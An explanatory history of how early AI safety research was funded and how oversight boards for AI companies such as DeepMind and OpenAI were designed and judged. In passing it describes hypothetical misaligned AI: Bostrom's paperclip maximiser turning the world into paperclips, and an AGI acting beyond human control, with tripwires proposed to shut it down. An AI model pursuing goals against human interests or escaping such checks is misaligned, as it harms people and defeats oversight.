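# How early AI safety research was funded, and how corporate oversight boards for AI were set up and judged

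## What the donors funded and what the oversight bodies were for

AI safety research is work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially more capable future ones, do what people intend without causing serious harm. From 2000 to the mid-2010s, a few private donors, several of whom had made their money in technology, provided most of the field's funding. They paid for its first institutes, and later for grant competitions and research posts. During the 2010s, founders and companies began to set up boards and committees meant to stop companies from deciding how to build and use powerful AI based on profit alone.

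The donors' funding and the oversight boards were both based on the premise that a company building AI is likely to take less care than the public would want. The company keeps much of the gain if things go well, while much of the harm would fall on other people if things go badly. Donors paid for research that companies were not doing, and the boards gave someone other than managers and shareholders a say within the company.

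### The field and its vocabulary

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that it covers any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on biased algorithms, misinformation and privacy. They concede that people in the field often use the term more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems. The early donors mostly had the narrow sense in mind. Work on bias and fairness developed in a largely separate community, under the name AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship of papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83% of collaborations were within one community or the other. A company's "ethics board" may deal with either subject, or with both.

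Much of the early concern was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. There is no settled test for it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the threshold at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of tests psychologists give people.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known illustration of how AI might pose one. In his story, a factory's AI has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, so it turns first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. This happens because its makers gave it a flawed goal and it is very good at achieving goals, even though it understands people perfectly well.

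Many people who took this argument seriously belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find where giving and work do the most good. Its followers often multiply the size of a possible outcome by its probability, so an unlikely catastrophe can outrank a smaller but certain harm. Roytburg and Miller report that critics say this reasoning draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI systems are already harming.

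### Why private donors came first

Early funding for AI safety was very small. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that organisations explicitly working on existential risk from AI spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Its estimates for 2015 and 2016 are $3.3 million and $6.6 million. The division of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) that covers AI received $184.87 million in 2014, according to AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*. That is more than a hundred times as much, but the comparison is rough. The NSF division also funds a good deal besides AI. The safety estimate, which first appeared on an effective altruism blog, leaves out mainstream computer science that might turn out to be relevant, such as methods for proving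 that a program behaves as its designers specified.

Universities did so little partly because leading AI researchers thought the danger was remote. In 2008 the president of their main professional association, the AAAI, convened a panel on the long-term future of the field. Its chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these questions even suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The panellists still thought more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Selman recalled in a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the warnings had come from outside AI and had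 seemed over-hyped. About five years after the panel, a good fraction of researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear.

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky pointed to careers as well, complaining in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity* that academic AI gave researchers little incentive to engage with these risks. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving and funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The first open competition for funding, in 2015, gives his complaint some support, since about 300 applicants asked for nearly $100 million. Academics do follow money, so applications are weak evidence of conviction, but they suggest that a lack of willing people was not the only problem.

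Companies had little reason to fund safety research, because the firm that pays for it shares the benefit of an avoided catastrophe with everybody, including competitors. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen describe the commercial incentives as comparatively weak. They wrote for Open Philanthropy, whose case for giving depends on companies underfunding this work, but the early staffing figures support their claim. AI Impacts estimated that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, which probably made it the second-largest technical safety group in the world.

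Less is documented about public agencies. Karnofsky wrote that some government funders were interested but seemed to work under heavy constraints, though he didn't say what these were. Agencies usually rely on established researchers to judge applications, so the profession's scepticism probably influenced their decisions too. Public money for safety came later. In February 2023, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals for research on making machine learning safe, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and the related foundation Good Ventures. NSF then announced $10.9 million for eleven projects, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the programme.

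That left individuals. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, which is useful for orientation, lists the investor Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as key funders up to 2012, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy for the decade after. Such donors could afford to lose their money if they were wrong, which mattered because there was an obvious objection to funding the work early. If dangerous systems were decades away, better-informed people might do the important work later and make the early efforts redundant. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a brief first survey of the subject from 2015, but argued that the systems might arrive sooner than expected and that a mature research field takes years to grow.

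The private route had a drawback. Karnofsky saw little overlap between the people at the new institutes and people with real experience in mainstream AI research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar point about the field since then, arguing that its researchers avoided academia's problems by working separately but perhaps gave up some of academia's strengths.

### How the money travelled

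The simplest way to fund research was to give money to an institute. Such a gift needs little paperwork and can arrive quickly, but it makes the institute dependent on what a few people choose to give. In 2013, one unusually large donation of about $525,000 made up roughly two-fifths of what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised. No comparable gift came the next year, and the total fell slightly even though the institute's other income had grown.

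Grantmakers followed more formal procedures. An organisation may spend a general support grant as it sees fit, whereas a project grant is tied to an agreed piece of work. General support suits a young field in which nobody knows which projects will matter. Karnofsky describes it as backing groups largely for their leadership and mission, more than for any immediate plan for results. The funder then has few agreed targets to hold them to afterwards.

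A donor that issues a request for proposals pays for the judgement of specialists as well as the research. The donor publishes a list of topics it wants studied, applicants write proposals, and a panel ranks them. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the 2015 competition, and Karnofsky wrote that it would have stayed out if its own non-technical staff had needed to pick the winners. The weakness of the method is that the panel can only choose among people who apply.

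Unlike a donor, an investor in a company receives shares, hopes for a return, and may get votes or a seat on the board. An investor who worries about AI may want a careful company to be among the leaders, but the same money also pays for building more powerful systems. The team behind the cryptocurrency firms FTX and Alameda Research led a large investment round in the AI company Anthropic in 2022, the same year that FTX financed AI safety grants through its Future Fund.

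Much of the charitable money went to field-building, which is spending on things like fellowships, workshops and career advice to draw people and institutions into a research area, in addition to any findings it pays for. Karnofsky argued that such support could be worthwhile even if the particular research came to nothing, because the people would still be there when they were needed. He may well be right, but that makes it hard to tell when the funding has failed.

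Grants and oversight bodies are usually judged by their counterfactual impact, meaning what would not have happened without them. Nobody can observe what would have happened if a donor had kept the money, so every estimate includes a guess. Even spending totals can mislead. AI Impacts assumed that a safety researcher cost a company about $300,000 a year, perhaps ten times the cost of a lightly funded researcher at a non-profit. If one person moved from the non-profit to the company, the field's recorded spending would rise sharply even though the number of researchers stayed the same.

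### Who can overrule an AI company

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Directors have a fiduciary duty, which means the law requires them to use their power carefully and loyally for the benefit of those they act for, not their own. In a business, those are generally the company and its shareholders.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose, stated in its charter, alongside shareholders' interests. Shareholders still elect the directors, and the public has no vote.

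A charity has no shareholders. *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (Michael Peregrine, Robert Louthian and Charles Elson, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) explains that a charity's directors owe their duty to its mission, even one as vague as benefiting humanity. This gives directors a legal reason to turn down profit, but they have no owner who can tell them what the mission requires.

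Companies have used many names for their oversight bodies, and the names reveal little. It is more useful to ask who appoints the members, whether their decisions bind the company, and who can dissolve the body. The usual answers for four common forms are these:

| Form | Who appoints the members? | Do decisions bind? | Who can dissolve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal committee | Management, usually from its own staff | Only while management chooses to honour them | Management |
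| Outside advisory panel | Usually the company | No | The company |
| Charity board controlling a company | Usually the sitting directors, who pick their successors | Yes; the board can replace the company's leaders | No shareholder; the directors can restructure, subject to charity law |
| Trustees who elect directors | Founders or the company at first, often the trustees later | Yes on who becomes a director, no on daily business | Anyone with power to amend the founding documents, which may include shareholders |

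An internal committee has the best view of what a company is doing because its members can ask colleagues directly, but they depend on the company for their salaries. Outsiders are freer to object, but they see only what the company shows them, and if it ignores their advice they can do little except complain in public or resign. Google closed one outside panel in 2019, about a week after announcing it. People outside the company could not even find out who sat on the ethics board that Google promised when it bought the laboratory DeepMind in 2014.

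A company can agree by contract to give an outside body binding powers, as Meta did with its Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram. But if the company breaks the contract, a court will often make it pay damages rather than order it to comply. Rights that are attached to shares or written into a company's charter are generally harder to escape.

OpenAI is the main example of control from above. It began as a charity in 2015 and later placed a profit-making business under its charity board. Anthropic gave a group of trustees a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors, and eventually most of them. The trustees choose the people who decide whether to release a product, so their influence is strong but slow, and it depends on directors who have their own fiduciary duties. The legal power may be hard to use in either arrangement, since a company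 also needs staff who will stay and investors who will keep paying. Peregrine and the co-authors inferred that several groups around OpenAI had not fully understood how much authority its charity board held.

### What the evidence is worth

Founders' records, such as annual reviews and fundraising posts, are often the only source for an institute's early budget. They are usually reliable about dates and sums, but much less reliable about why things happened, because the writers were asking for money or defending a decision.

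Grantmakers' reviews give reasons and sometimes admit doubts, but the grantmakers are usually judging their own choices. Karnofsky acknowledged that advisers and the effective altruism community might have formed an "echo chamber" around Open Philanthropy. This is hard to correct, even by seeking outside opinion. Staff asked 35 AI researchers to talk, making a point of seeking out sceptics, and had held 25 of these conversations when Karnofsky wrote. The conversations left staff slightly more confident, but a few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be highly sceptical had declined to talk.

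For boards that met in private, the only available evidence may be journalism based on unnamed sources. People who talk to reporters about a quarrel have often taken part in it, and readers can't judge their motives without knowing who they are. Agreement between several reports is weaker evidence if the same person spoke to all the reporters. Court exhibits can be better because they include emails written at the time by people who didn't expect them to be published. But lawyers choose exhibits to win a case, and an email may record a bargaining position or a bad mood rather than a settled view.

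Academic studies set out their methods, so readers can check them, but they tend to come late and to measure what is easy to count. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* follows the field's ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasting, prize competitions and research papers. Roytburg and Miller counted only work in conference proceedings from 2020 onward, so their figures omit the web forums and the years when private donors were almost the only funders.

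## The first institutes and their donors, 2000 to 2013

In July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher aged 20, founded the oldest AI safety institute, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins), who also provided its first funding. Futurists used "singularity" to mean the point at which machines start improving themselves faster than people can follow. The institute began with a plan to build an AI, and until 2006 its tax forms stated its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

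"Friendly" meant that the AI's goals would fit reasonably well with what people want. In 2012 Karnofsky summarised the argument for needing such an AI. He was criticising it, but the institute's director had read the text in draft. The argument started from the possibility that someone would build a vastly superhuman AGI within 20 to 100 years. The AGI would probably have a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and would act to get the highest score. Nobody would be able to stop it. The things people value are a tiny part of all the things a machine might pursue, so without great care in its design the AGI would be as deadly as the one in Bostrom's paperclip story. Somebody therefore had to work out a theory of Friendliness before the first AGI existed.

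Yudkowsky didn't hold all of these beliefs at first. He concluded only between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligent machine would not necessarily follow human morality. The institute revised its stated purpose several times afterwards, adding the word "safe" in 2007 and the creation of a research community in 2010. It was still involved in AI development, and in 2008 it supported OpenCog, a project to build AGI led by its own director of research, Ben Goertzel. By 2013 its purpose was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and it would build such an intelligence only "as necessary".

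The institute had little money at first. It began taking donations in April 2001, once it had tax-exempt status. That summer it started work on a programming language for AI, which it abandoned in 2003. In *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), Brandon Reinhart found from the institute's tax filings for 2002 to 2009 that it had paid Yudkowsky through research grants until 2005. At the end of 2004 it had about $32,450 in hand. In February 2005, under a new executive director, Tyler Emerson, it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, which had far more rich people interested in technology.

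### Thiel, Tallinn and the accounts

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became a donor within a year of the move. In the winter of 2005–06 he led a fundraiser that matched donations up to $100,000, and in February 2006 he joined the institute's board of advisers. That May the institute held the first Singularity Summit, an annual conference it set up with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

Thiel and a few others supplied most of the revenue, though Reinhart had expected many enthusiasts giving small sums. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. Reinhart had no tie to the institute at first but decided to donate after reading the filings, and MIRI's *Top Contributors* now credits him with $50,050. His donations are a reason to discount his praise for the institute's efficiency, but not the sums he reported, which anyone can check.

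Thiel may not have shared the institute's fears. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that Thiel said at the 2009 Summit that the biggest worry was the Singularity taking too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. Karnofsky had the same impression of Thiel and Kurzweil from watching their Summit talks, and thought they might be backing the institute for the sake of the conference or to stir up interest in ambitious technology.

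Jaan Tallinn engaged much more closely with the argument. He and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched gifts to the institute up to $125,000 between December 2010 and January 2011. In an exchange with Karnofsky that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn praised the Summit as a place to spread the institute's ideas but wanted more research that would make AGI development safer. One example was "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AGI if it began to behave abnormally. Tallinn admitted that nobody could yet put an exact value on such tools.

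The institute's income had grown faster than its controls. In November 2009 Amy Willey Labenz, an intern, discovered that a former contractor had embezzled $118,803. The budget that year was $541,080. The institute recovered part of the money through legal action and made Willey Labenz its chief compliance officer.

Fuller accounts are available from 2010. These figures come from the filings reproduced in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, with officers' pay and other wages added together in the last column:

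| Year | Total revenue | Donations | Events and other services | Spending | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $644,669 | $201,200 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $955,744 | $320,630 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $1,314,099 | $428,321 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 | $702,093 | $301,389 |

The staff was evidently very small. In 2010 all of the recorded pay went to officers, although interns and visiting fellows also did some of the work. Donations doubled between 2011 and 2013, but the single gift of about $525,000 accounts for most of the increase. Sales of assets added about $700,000 to total revenue in the last two years. Spending almost halved in 2013, after the institute had given up its conference. It finished that year with net assets of nearly $1.8 million, enough for two and a half years at the same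 rate of spending, whereas in 2011 Reinhart had warned that its reserves would last less than a year.

MIRI's donor list, last updated in April 2026, puts the Thiel Foundation's lifetime giving at $1,627,000 and Tallinn's at $1,631,447. Tallinn's figure includes matching funds that his gifts brought in, so the two are not quite comparable. Thiel seems to have stopped giving to AI safety after 2015, according to Timelines Wiki, while Tallinn became one of the field's main funders.

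### Oxford and Cambridge

Two British universities gave the subject a more respectable setting. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, within the philosophy faculty and a new interdisciplinary school endowed by the technology author James Martin. Tallinn, the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012, though Timelines Wiki dates its launch to 2013. Both institutes studied other threats as well as AI.

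The institutes hosted by universities also took money from private donors. Fortune (2020) names Tallinn as a prominent donor to the Oxford institute and Musk as another of its funders. Oxford's AI work was not clearly better funded than the Singularity Institute's. AI Impacts estimated that the whole field spent $1.75 million in 2014. The Singularity Institute, by then called MIRI, spent $947,787 of that, which leaves about $800,000 for Oxford and everyone else. This is a rough subtraction and leaves out Oxford's work on other risks.

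The clearest gain was credibility, which Bostrom had as an Oxford philosopher who could publish and teach, and some of which passed to people outside the university. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic collection he edited with Milan Ćirković in 2008, included chapters by Yudkowsky, who had no degree. In the exchange with Karnofsky, Tallinn's evidence that professionals took Yudkowsky seriously was a remark that Moshe Looks, a Google researcher, made at a conference in Oxford. The Singularity Institute had few comparable endorsements, and Karnofsky counted this against it.

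An institute inside a university has less freedom than an independent charity, because it needs its host's consent to recruit staff or accept a gift. The Singularity Institute, an independent charity, could hire anyone its board liked, and in 2011 it made Luke Muehlhauser its executive director a few months after he had arrived as an intern. At Oxford, the need for consent eventually led to the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. By the institute's own account, the philosophy faculty froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Anders Sandberg, one of its longest-serving researchers, blamed a mismatch between a fast-moving group and a faculty with rigid rules and slow decisions. The faculty's reasons are less well documented. The freeze does show that willing donors could not keep the institute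 open, because its host controlled whether it could take their money.

### How the network reached DeepMind

Some donors also invested in AI companies. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, and found their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Institute. The two fullest accounts differ in the details. Hodson writes that Hassabis spent a year seeking an invitation to the Singularity Summit of August 2010, and gave a talk there mainly hoping for a minute with Thiel. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) sets the meeting at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco town house and reports that Yudkowsky introduced them. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess and planned to use the game to start a conversation.

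Both accounts could be true if the party followed the conference. The later account is the better source for the meeting itself because Hassabis spoke to its reporters on the record. He had refused to talk to Hodson, and most of Hodson's 25 sources were anonymous.

Hodson reports that DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. Metz and colleagues also give £1.4 million, or roughly $2.25 million, but attribute it to Thiel and his venture capital firm together. Either way, the investment was larger than everything the Thiel Foundation has given MIRI.

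About two years after the Thiel investment, Musk told Hassabis about his plan to settle Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth, and Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow people there. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk hadn't considered this, and he soon invested to be closer to the technology. They give no figure for his stake.

Tallinn was also an early investor in DeepMind. Fortune reports that this experience first prompted his concern about superhuman AI, but the dates make that doubtful. DeepMind was officially founded on 15 November 2010, and by 21 December Tallinn was already matching donations to the Singularity Institute. His concern more likely came first, or at least grew alongside his interest in DeepMind.

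Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Hodson gives the price as $600 million, but Metz and colleagues report an offer of $650 million. Hodson adds that the early investors made a return of 5,000%, which on £1.4 million would be a profit of about £70 million. Thiel had wanted AGI to arrive sooner, so his gift and his investment did not conflict. Tallinn and Musk, however, were funding a technology they feared, and critics later argued that safety donors had helped to start an AI race.

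### Karnofsky's 2012 assessment

Holden Karnofsky, a possible funder, wrote the most thorough early review of the Singularity Institute. He had co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and people kept asking it to evaluate the institute. In a June 2010 post for GiveWell, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. In May 2012, after long discussions with its staff and supporters, he explained why in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He posted it on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky had founded, where the institute's supporters would see it.

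Karnofsky made three objections to the case for the institute's work. The first was that an AGI built to maximise a Friendly utility function would still be extraordinarily dangerous. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the proof of its Friendliness, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. The designers might have chosen the wrong values or translated the right ones wrongly into mathematics, or the machine's picture of the world might be faulty. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where researchers have often proved a system secure and then found an error in the proof or in their definition of security. By the institute's own reasoning, a small error would be enough for catastrophe, and there would be no chance to experiment first.

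This objection argues against relying on a theory of Friendliness, but it accepts much of what the institute believed about the danger of AGI. Karnofsky proposed a safer course in his second objection, that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. An agent works out which action would best achieve some goal and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but only displays the result. Google Maps, for instance, scores possible routes and shows the best one, which the user can ignore. Karnofsky argued that nearly all software worked this way and that AGI probably could too. People could then question a tool-AGI about its reasoning, and even use it to solve the problem of Friendliness. He thought the institute was encouraging the more dangerous design by assuming that AGI must be an agent.

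He had heard several replies to this, including that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone reckless enough to do so would hardly stop to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy for that problem was security.

The third objection was that the institute's scenario depended on too many specific events, including a sudden jump to AGI. If progress were gradual, people would have powerful specialised programs long before AGI, and these might change the world so much that earlier theory became useless. He likened some of the work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant. Overall, he concluded that the institute would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it had on the risk of extinction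 would be an increase.

Karnofsky was just as critical of the organisation. He wrote that it had published a great deal without answering his basic objections, had won few impressive endorsements and avoided tests that it might fail. Its supporters seemed to believe that they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to back this up. It spent much of its time on blog posts and rationality training, and relatively little on AI theory. In his notes from a February 2011 interview with its staff, for example, Karnofsky (2011) recorded that its president, Michael Vassar, was planning a panel of eminent experts to sort out the research on subjects such as diet and nutrition. He also brought up the theft, which he thought pointed to a major failure of hiring or financial controls.

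Some supporters argued that the stakes justified a donation even if the institute had only a tiny chance of success. Karnofsky rejected this reasoning and noted that the institute's leading figures did too. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to save their money for better organisations that might appear later, which he thought would do more for the institute's mission than giving to the institute now.

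### The replies and what changed

After reading the draft, Muehlhauser wrote that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser described improvements under way. For example, the institute had consolidated its bank accounts, and three or four people now checked them regularly. When he became director and phoned the institute's advisers, most were pleased, because nobody there had ever asked for their advice before.

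Yudkowsky wrote in the same discussion that better management would have been impossible without more money. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, saying that many of the changes had cost less than things the institute had already paid for, such as Goertzel's AGI research. Yudkowsky then explained that he had known he couldn't run the organisation, that the people he had hoped would run it had failed, and that donations had kept it going until it found Muehlhauser. This is a fair point in favour of patient donors, but it also means that for about a decade they had paid for an institute whose founder knew its management was not working.

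Other readers were divided. One, who had seen the same thing at Wikimedia charities, thought it normal for a small group of enthusiasts to take years to become a professional organisation. Another asked whether the institute, if it had overlooked standard advice on running a charity, might also be overlooking basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers.

Yudkowsky did not concede the point about tools and agents, although he allowed that there might be some difference in safety. He argued that calling a system a tool does not make the underlying mathematics much easier to get right. Several commenters raised more practical problems. One observed that a tool could produce a plan so complicated that people would follow it without understanding what it did. Another, a systems administrator, described writing programs that first answered questions and then, once they proved reliable,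 were allowed to act with as little human input as possible. This was a strong reply to Karnofsky, who had blamed the decision to release an agent on short-sighted greed, because the administrator was only trying to save work.

The institute changed a great deal in the months after the review. It began a monthly newsletter in August, held its first workshop on mathematical research in November, and sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University in December. In January 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its rationality training moved to a separate body, the Center for Applied Rationality. The review probably strengthened the case for reforms that Muehlhauser already wanted, but it didn't cause all of these changes. He had become director six months before it appeared, and the institute had announced the new centre three days before.

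In October 2013 Karnofsky discussed strategy with the institute's leaders, and Open Philanthropy (2013) published the conversation. Yudkowsky's next task was to write up open problems in Friendly AI, while Muehlhauser and two colleagues ran the administration and the workshops. The mathematician Paul Christiano was developing a result from the November workshop. The organization was now much closer to a research institute than it had been when Karnofsky visited in 2011.

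Karnofsky's opinion of AI risk as a cause rose faster than his opinion of MIRI. In 2012 he had already called existential risk a fairly promising area for donors, and in 2016 he publicly listed the importance of AI risk among three major questions on which he had changed his mind. That year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about its research. It was reporting the judgement of three people, including Karnofsky.

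## Google's promised ethics board for DeepMind, 2014 to 2021

While Tallinn and other donors were paying outsiders to study the dangers of AGI, DeepMind's founders tried to write safeguards into the sale of their company. Google accepted two unusual conditions when it bought DeepMind in January 2014. According to Trusted Reviews' *What is Google DeepMind?*, Google had to set up an ethics and safety board to oversee DeepMind's work, and nobody could use that work for military purposes or intelligence gathering.

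In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner, a former DeepMind research scientist, quotes Hassabis as saying that under the acquisition agreement "no technology coming out of DeepMind" would serve military or intelligence purposes. Neither company has published the agreement, so outsiders can't check whether the ban had exceptions or an end date, or who could sue over a breach.

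Hodson writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to pay for its research by designing games, so Hassabis did not need to sell. This put the founders in a good position to bargain with Google. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating because he wanted Google's money and computing power without giving up control of the laboratory.

Hodson also revealed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. Senior London barristers drew it up, and both companies signed it in the year before the sale. It was meant to stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. If DeepMind ever created AGI, an Ethics Board would control the core technology. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing. A second source, close to both companies, said all three DeepMind founders sat on the board.

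The evidence for these terms comes from two anonymous people, at least one of whom thought well of the arrangement. DeepMind did not deny that the agreement existed, but refused to answer detailed questions about it. It told Hodson that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

Even if Hodson's sources were right about every term, the agreement had a gap, because the board's main power began only when AGI existed and there is no settled test for that. Google and DeepMind could have released increasingly strong systems for years without either of them declaring that AGI existed. The agreement would also have been awkward to enforce. If Google had broken it, the people with the best reason to sue would have been those running DeepMind, but Google was DeepMind's only shareholder and could normally have replaced its directors.

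### The meeting at SpaceX

In August 2015 the people who were supposed to oversee DeepMind met at the California headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. According to Metz and colleagues, DeepMind's three founders attended, along with Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and its chairman, Eric Schmidt. The others were Musk, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk.

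In the discussion, Suleyman warned that the public would turn against Google as AI took people's jobs, and argued that the company should share its wealth with those who lost work. Musk agreed with him. Schmidt thought the worries were overblown, and Page expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed. Page and Schmidt ran the company that the board was supposed to restrain, and they saw little need for restraint.

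Four months later, Musk helped found OpenAI, a rival laboratory, and Hoffman was among its first backers. This created a conflict of interest, because DeepMind could hardly keep showing its plans to people who were funding a competitor. Ord, a philosopher, was the only outside member with no obvious stake in a technology company, and he was not going to oversee Google alone.

The board seems to have met only once, informally, in 2015, after which the company effectively abandoned it. This account comes from a short chronology of DeepMind's governance by Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at the laboratory, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in the blog post *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*.

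This is hard to reconcile with Hodson, who in 2019 described the Ethics Board as still existing and having legal force. Both accounts may be accurate. A board whose job was to control AGI had nothing to decide until somebody built it, so the board could have kept its legal powers without ever meeting. Or the gathering at SpaceX may have been a looser advisory group, and the board in the Review Agreement a separate body that included the founders. The published evidence doesn't show whether either explanation is right.

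### The unnamed members

Neither Google nor DeepMind would say who sat on the board, although reporters and academics kept asking. By the time of Hodson's article, the names had been secret for five years.

There is a case for keeping board members' names private, because members of a public board attract lobbying and personal attacks, and Google's public advisory council of 2019 did not last long. But the 2015 SpaceX guest list included the three most powerful people at Google and two investors with interests elsewhere. Without a public list, nobody outside could point this out or learn that the board had stopped meeting, so people were still reassured by the promise long after the meetings ended.

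In October 2017 DeepMind launched DeepMind Ethics & Society, a research unit with a public membership list. Its outside fellows included Bostrom and the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs. The unit studied how AI affects society, including privacy, fairness and work. It had a different role from the ethics board Google had promised, though the two were easy to confuse. The fellows could advise on and criticise research, but they had no authority over what DeepMind built or what Google did with the results.

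### Project Mario

The founders, meanwhile, had begun to seek a stronger arrangement in talks with Google called Project Mario. Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* (2026), excerpted in *Colossus* magazine. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. Those interviews make him the best-informed writer on the subject, but they also mean that his account leans towards Hassabis's side of the negotiation, as Hassabis remembered it some years later.

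One proposal was a "3-3-3" board, with three seats each for DeepMind, Google and independent outsiders. Five votes make a majority on a board of nine, so neither company could have won a vote on its own, and the outsiders would have decided any disagreement between them. This would have been a great improvement on the group that met at SpaceX, where nobody had a defined vote. But whoever picked the outsiders would have had a good chance of controlling the board.

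By 2016 the talks had produced a term sheet, a summary of the main points of a deal. Companies use term sheets to check that they agree in principle before they pay lawyers to write the full contract. Most provisions in a term sheet are usually not legally binding, and either side can still withdraw.

A shareholder who owns a whole company can usually rewrite its constitution and abolish its board, so a new board would not have solved the problem of ownership. DeepMind's managers therefore proposed to turn the company into a "global interest company". This would have been a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form common among charities. Such a company has no shareholders and pays no dividends. Its members promise to pay a small fixed sum if it fails, and they hold the powers that shareholders would have elsewhere. Google could have continued to finance DeepMind and use its inventions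 under contract, but would no longer have owned it.

The founders needed a believable alternative to Google's money, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion, more than all donations to AI safety up to that point. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, by Hodson's figures, and spent £200 million on staff alone. Hoffman's money would have covered less than three years of losses at that rate, and about eighteen months at the 2019 rate, when the loss reached £477 million, or about $660 million. DeepMind also relied on Google's computers. The pledge may have strengthened the founders' position in the talks, but it could not have made them independent.

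The second term sheet, in 2018, dealt with this by having Google provide $15 billion over ten years. That would have averaged $1.5 billion a year, more than twice what DeepMind lost in 2019. This was close to ideal for the founders, who would have had Google's money without Google as their owner. But they would still have depended on a single source of funds, and towards the end of the ten years they would have had to consider who would pay next.

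Google never turned the term sheet into a contract. Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that the talks had ended, and *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy* (2021), a podcast from the same newspaper, dates their end to April. Olson's sources said the founders had asked for the legal structure of a nonprofit because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Singh (2021) adds in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that a partial spin-out was among the other options.

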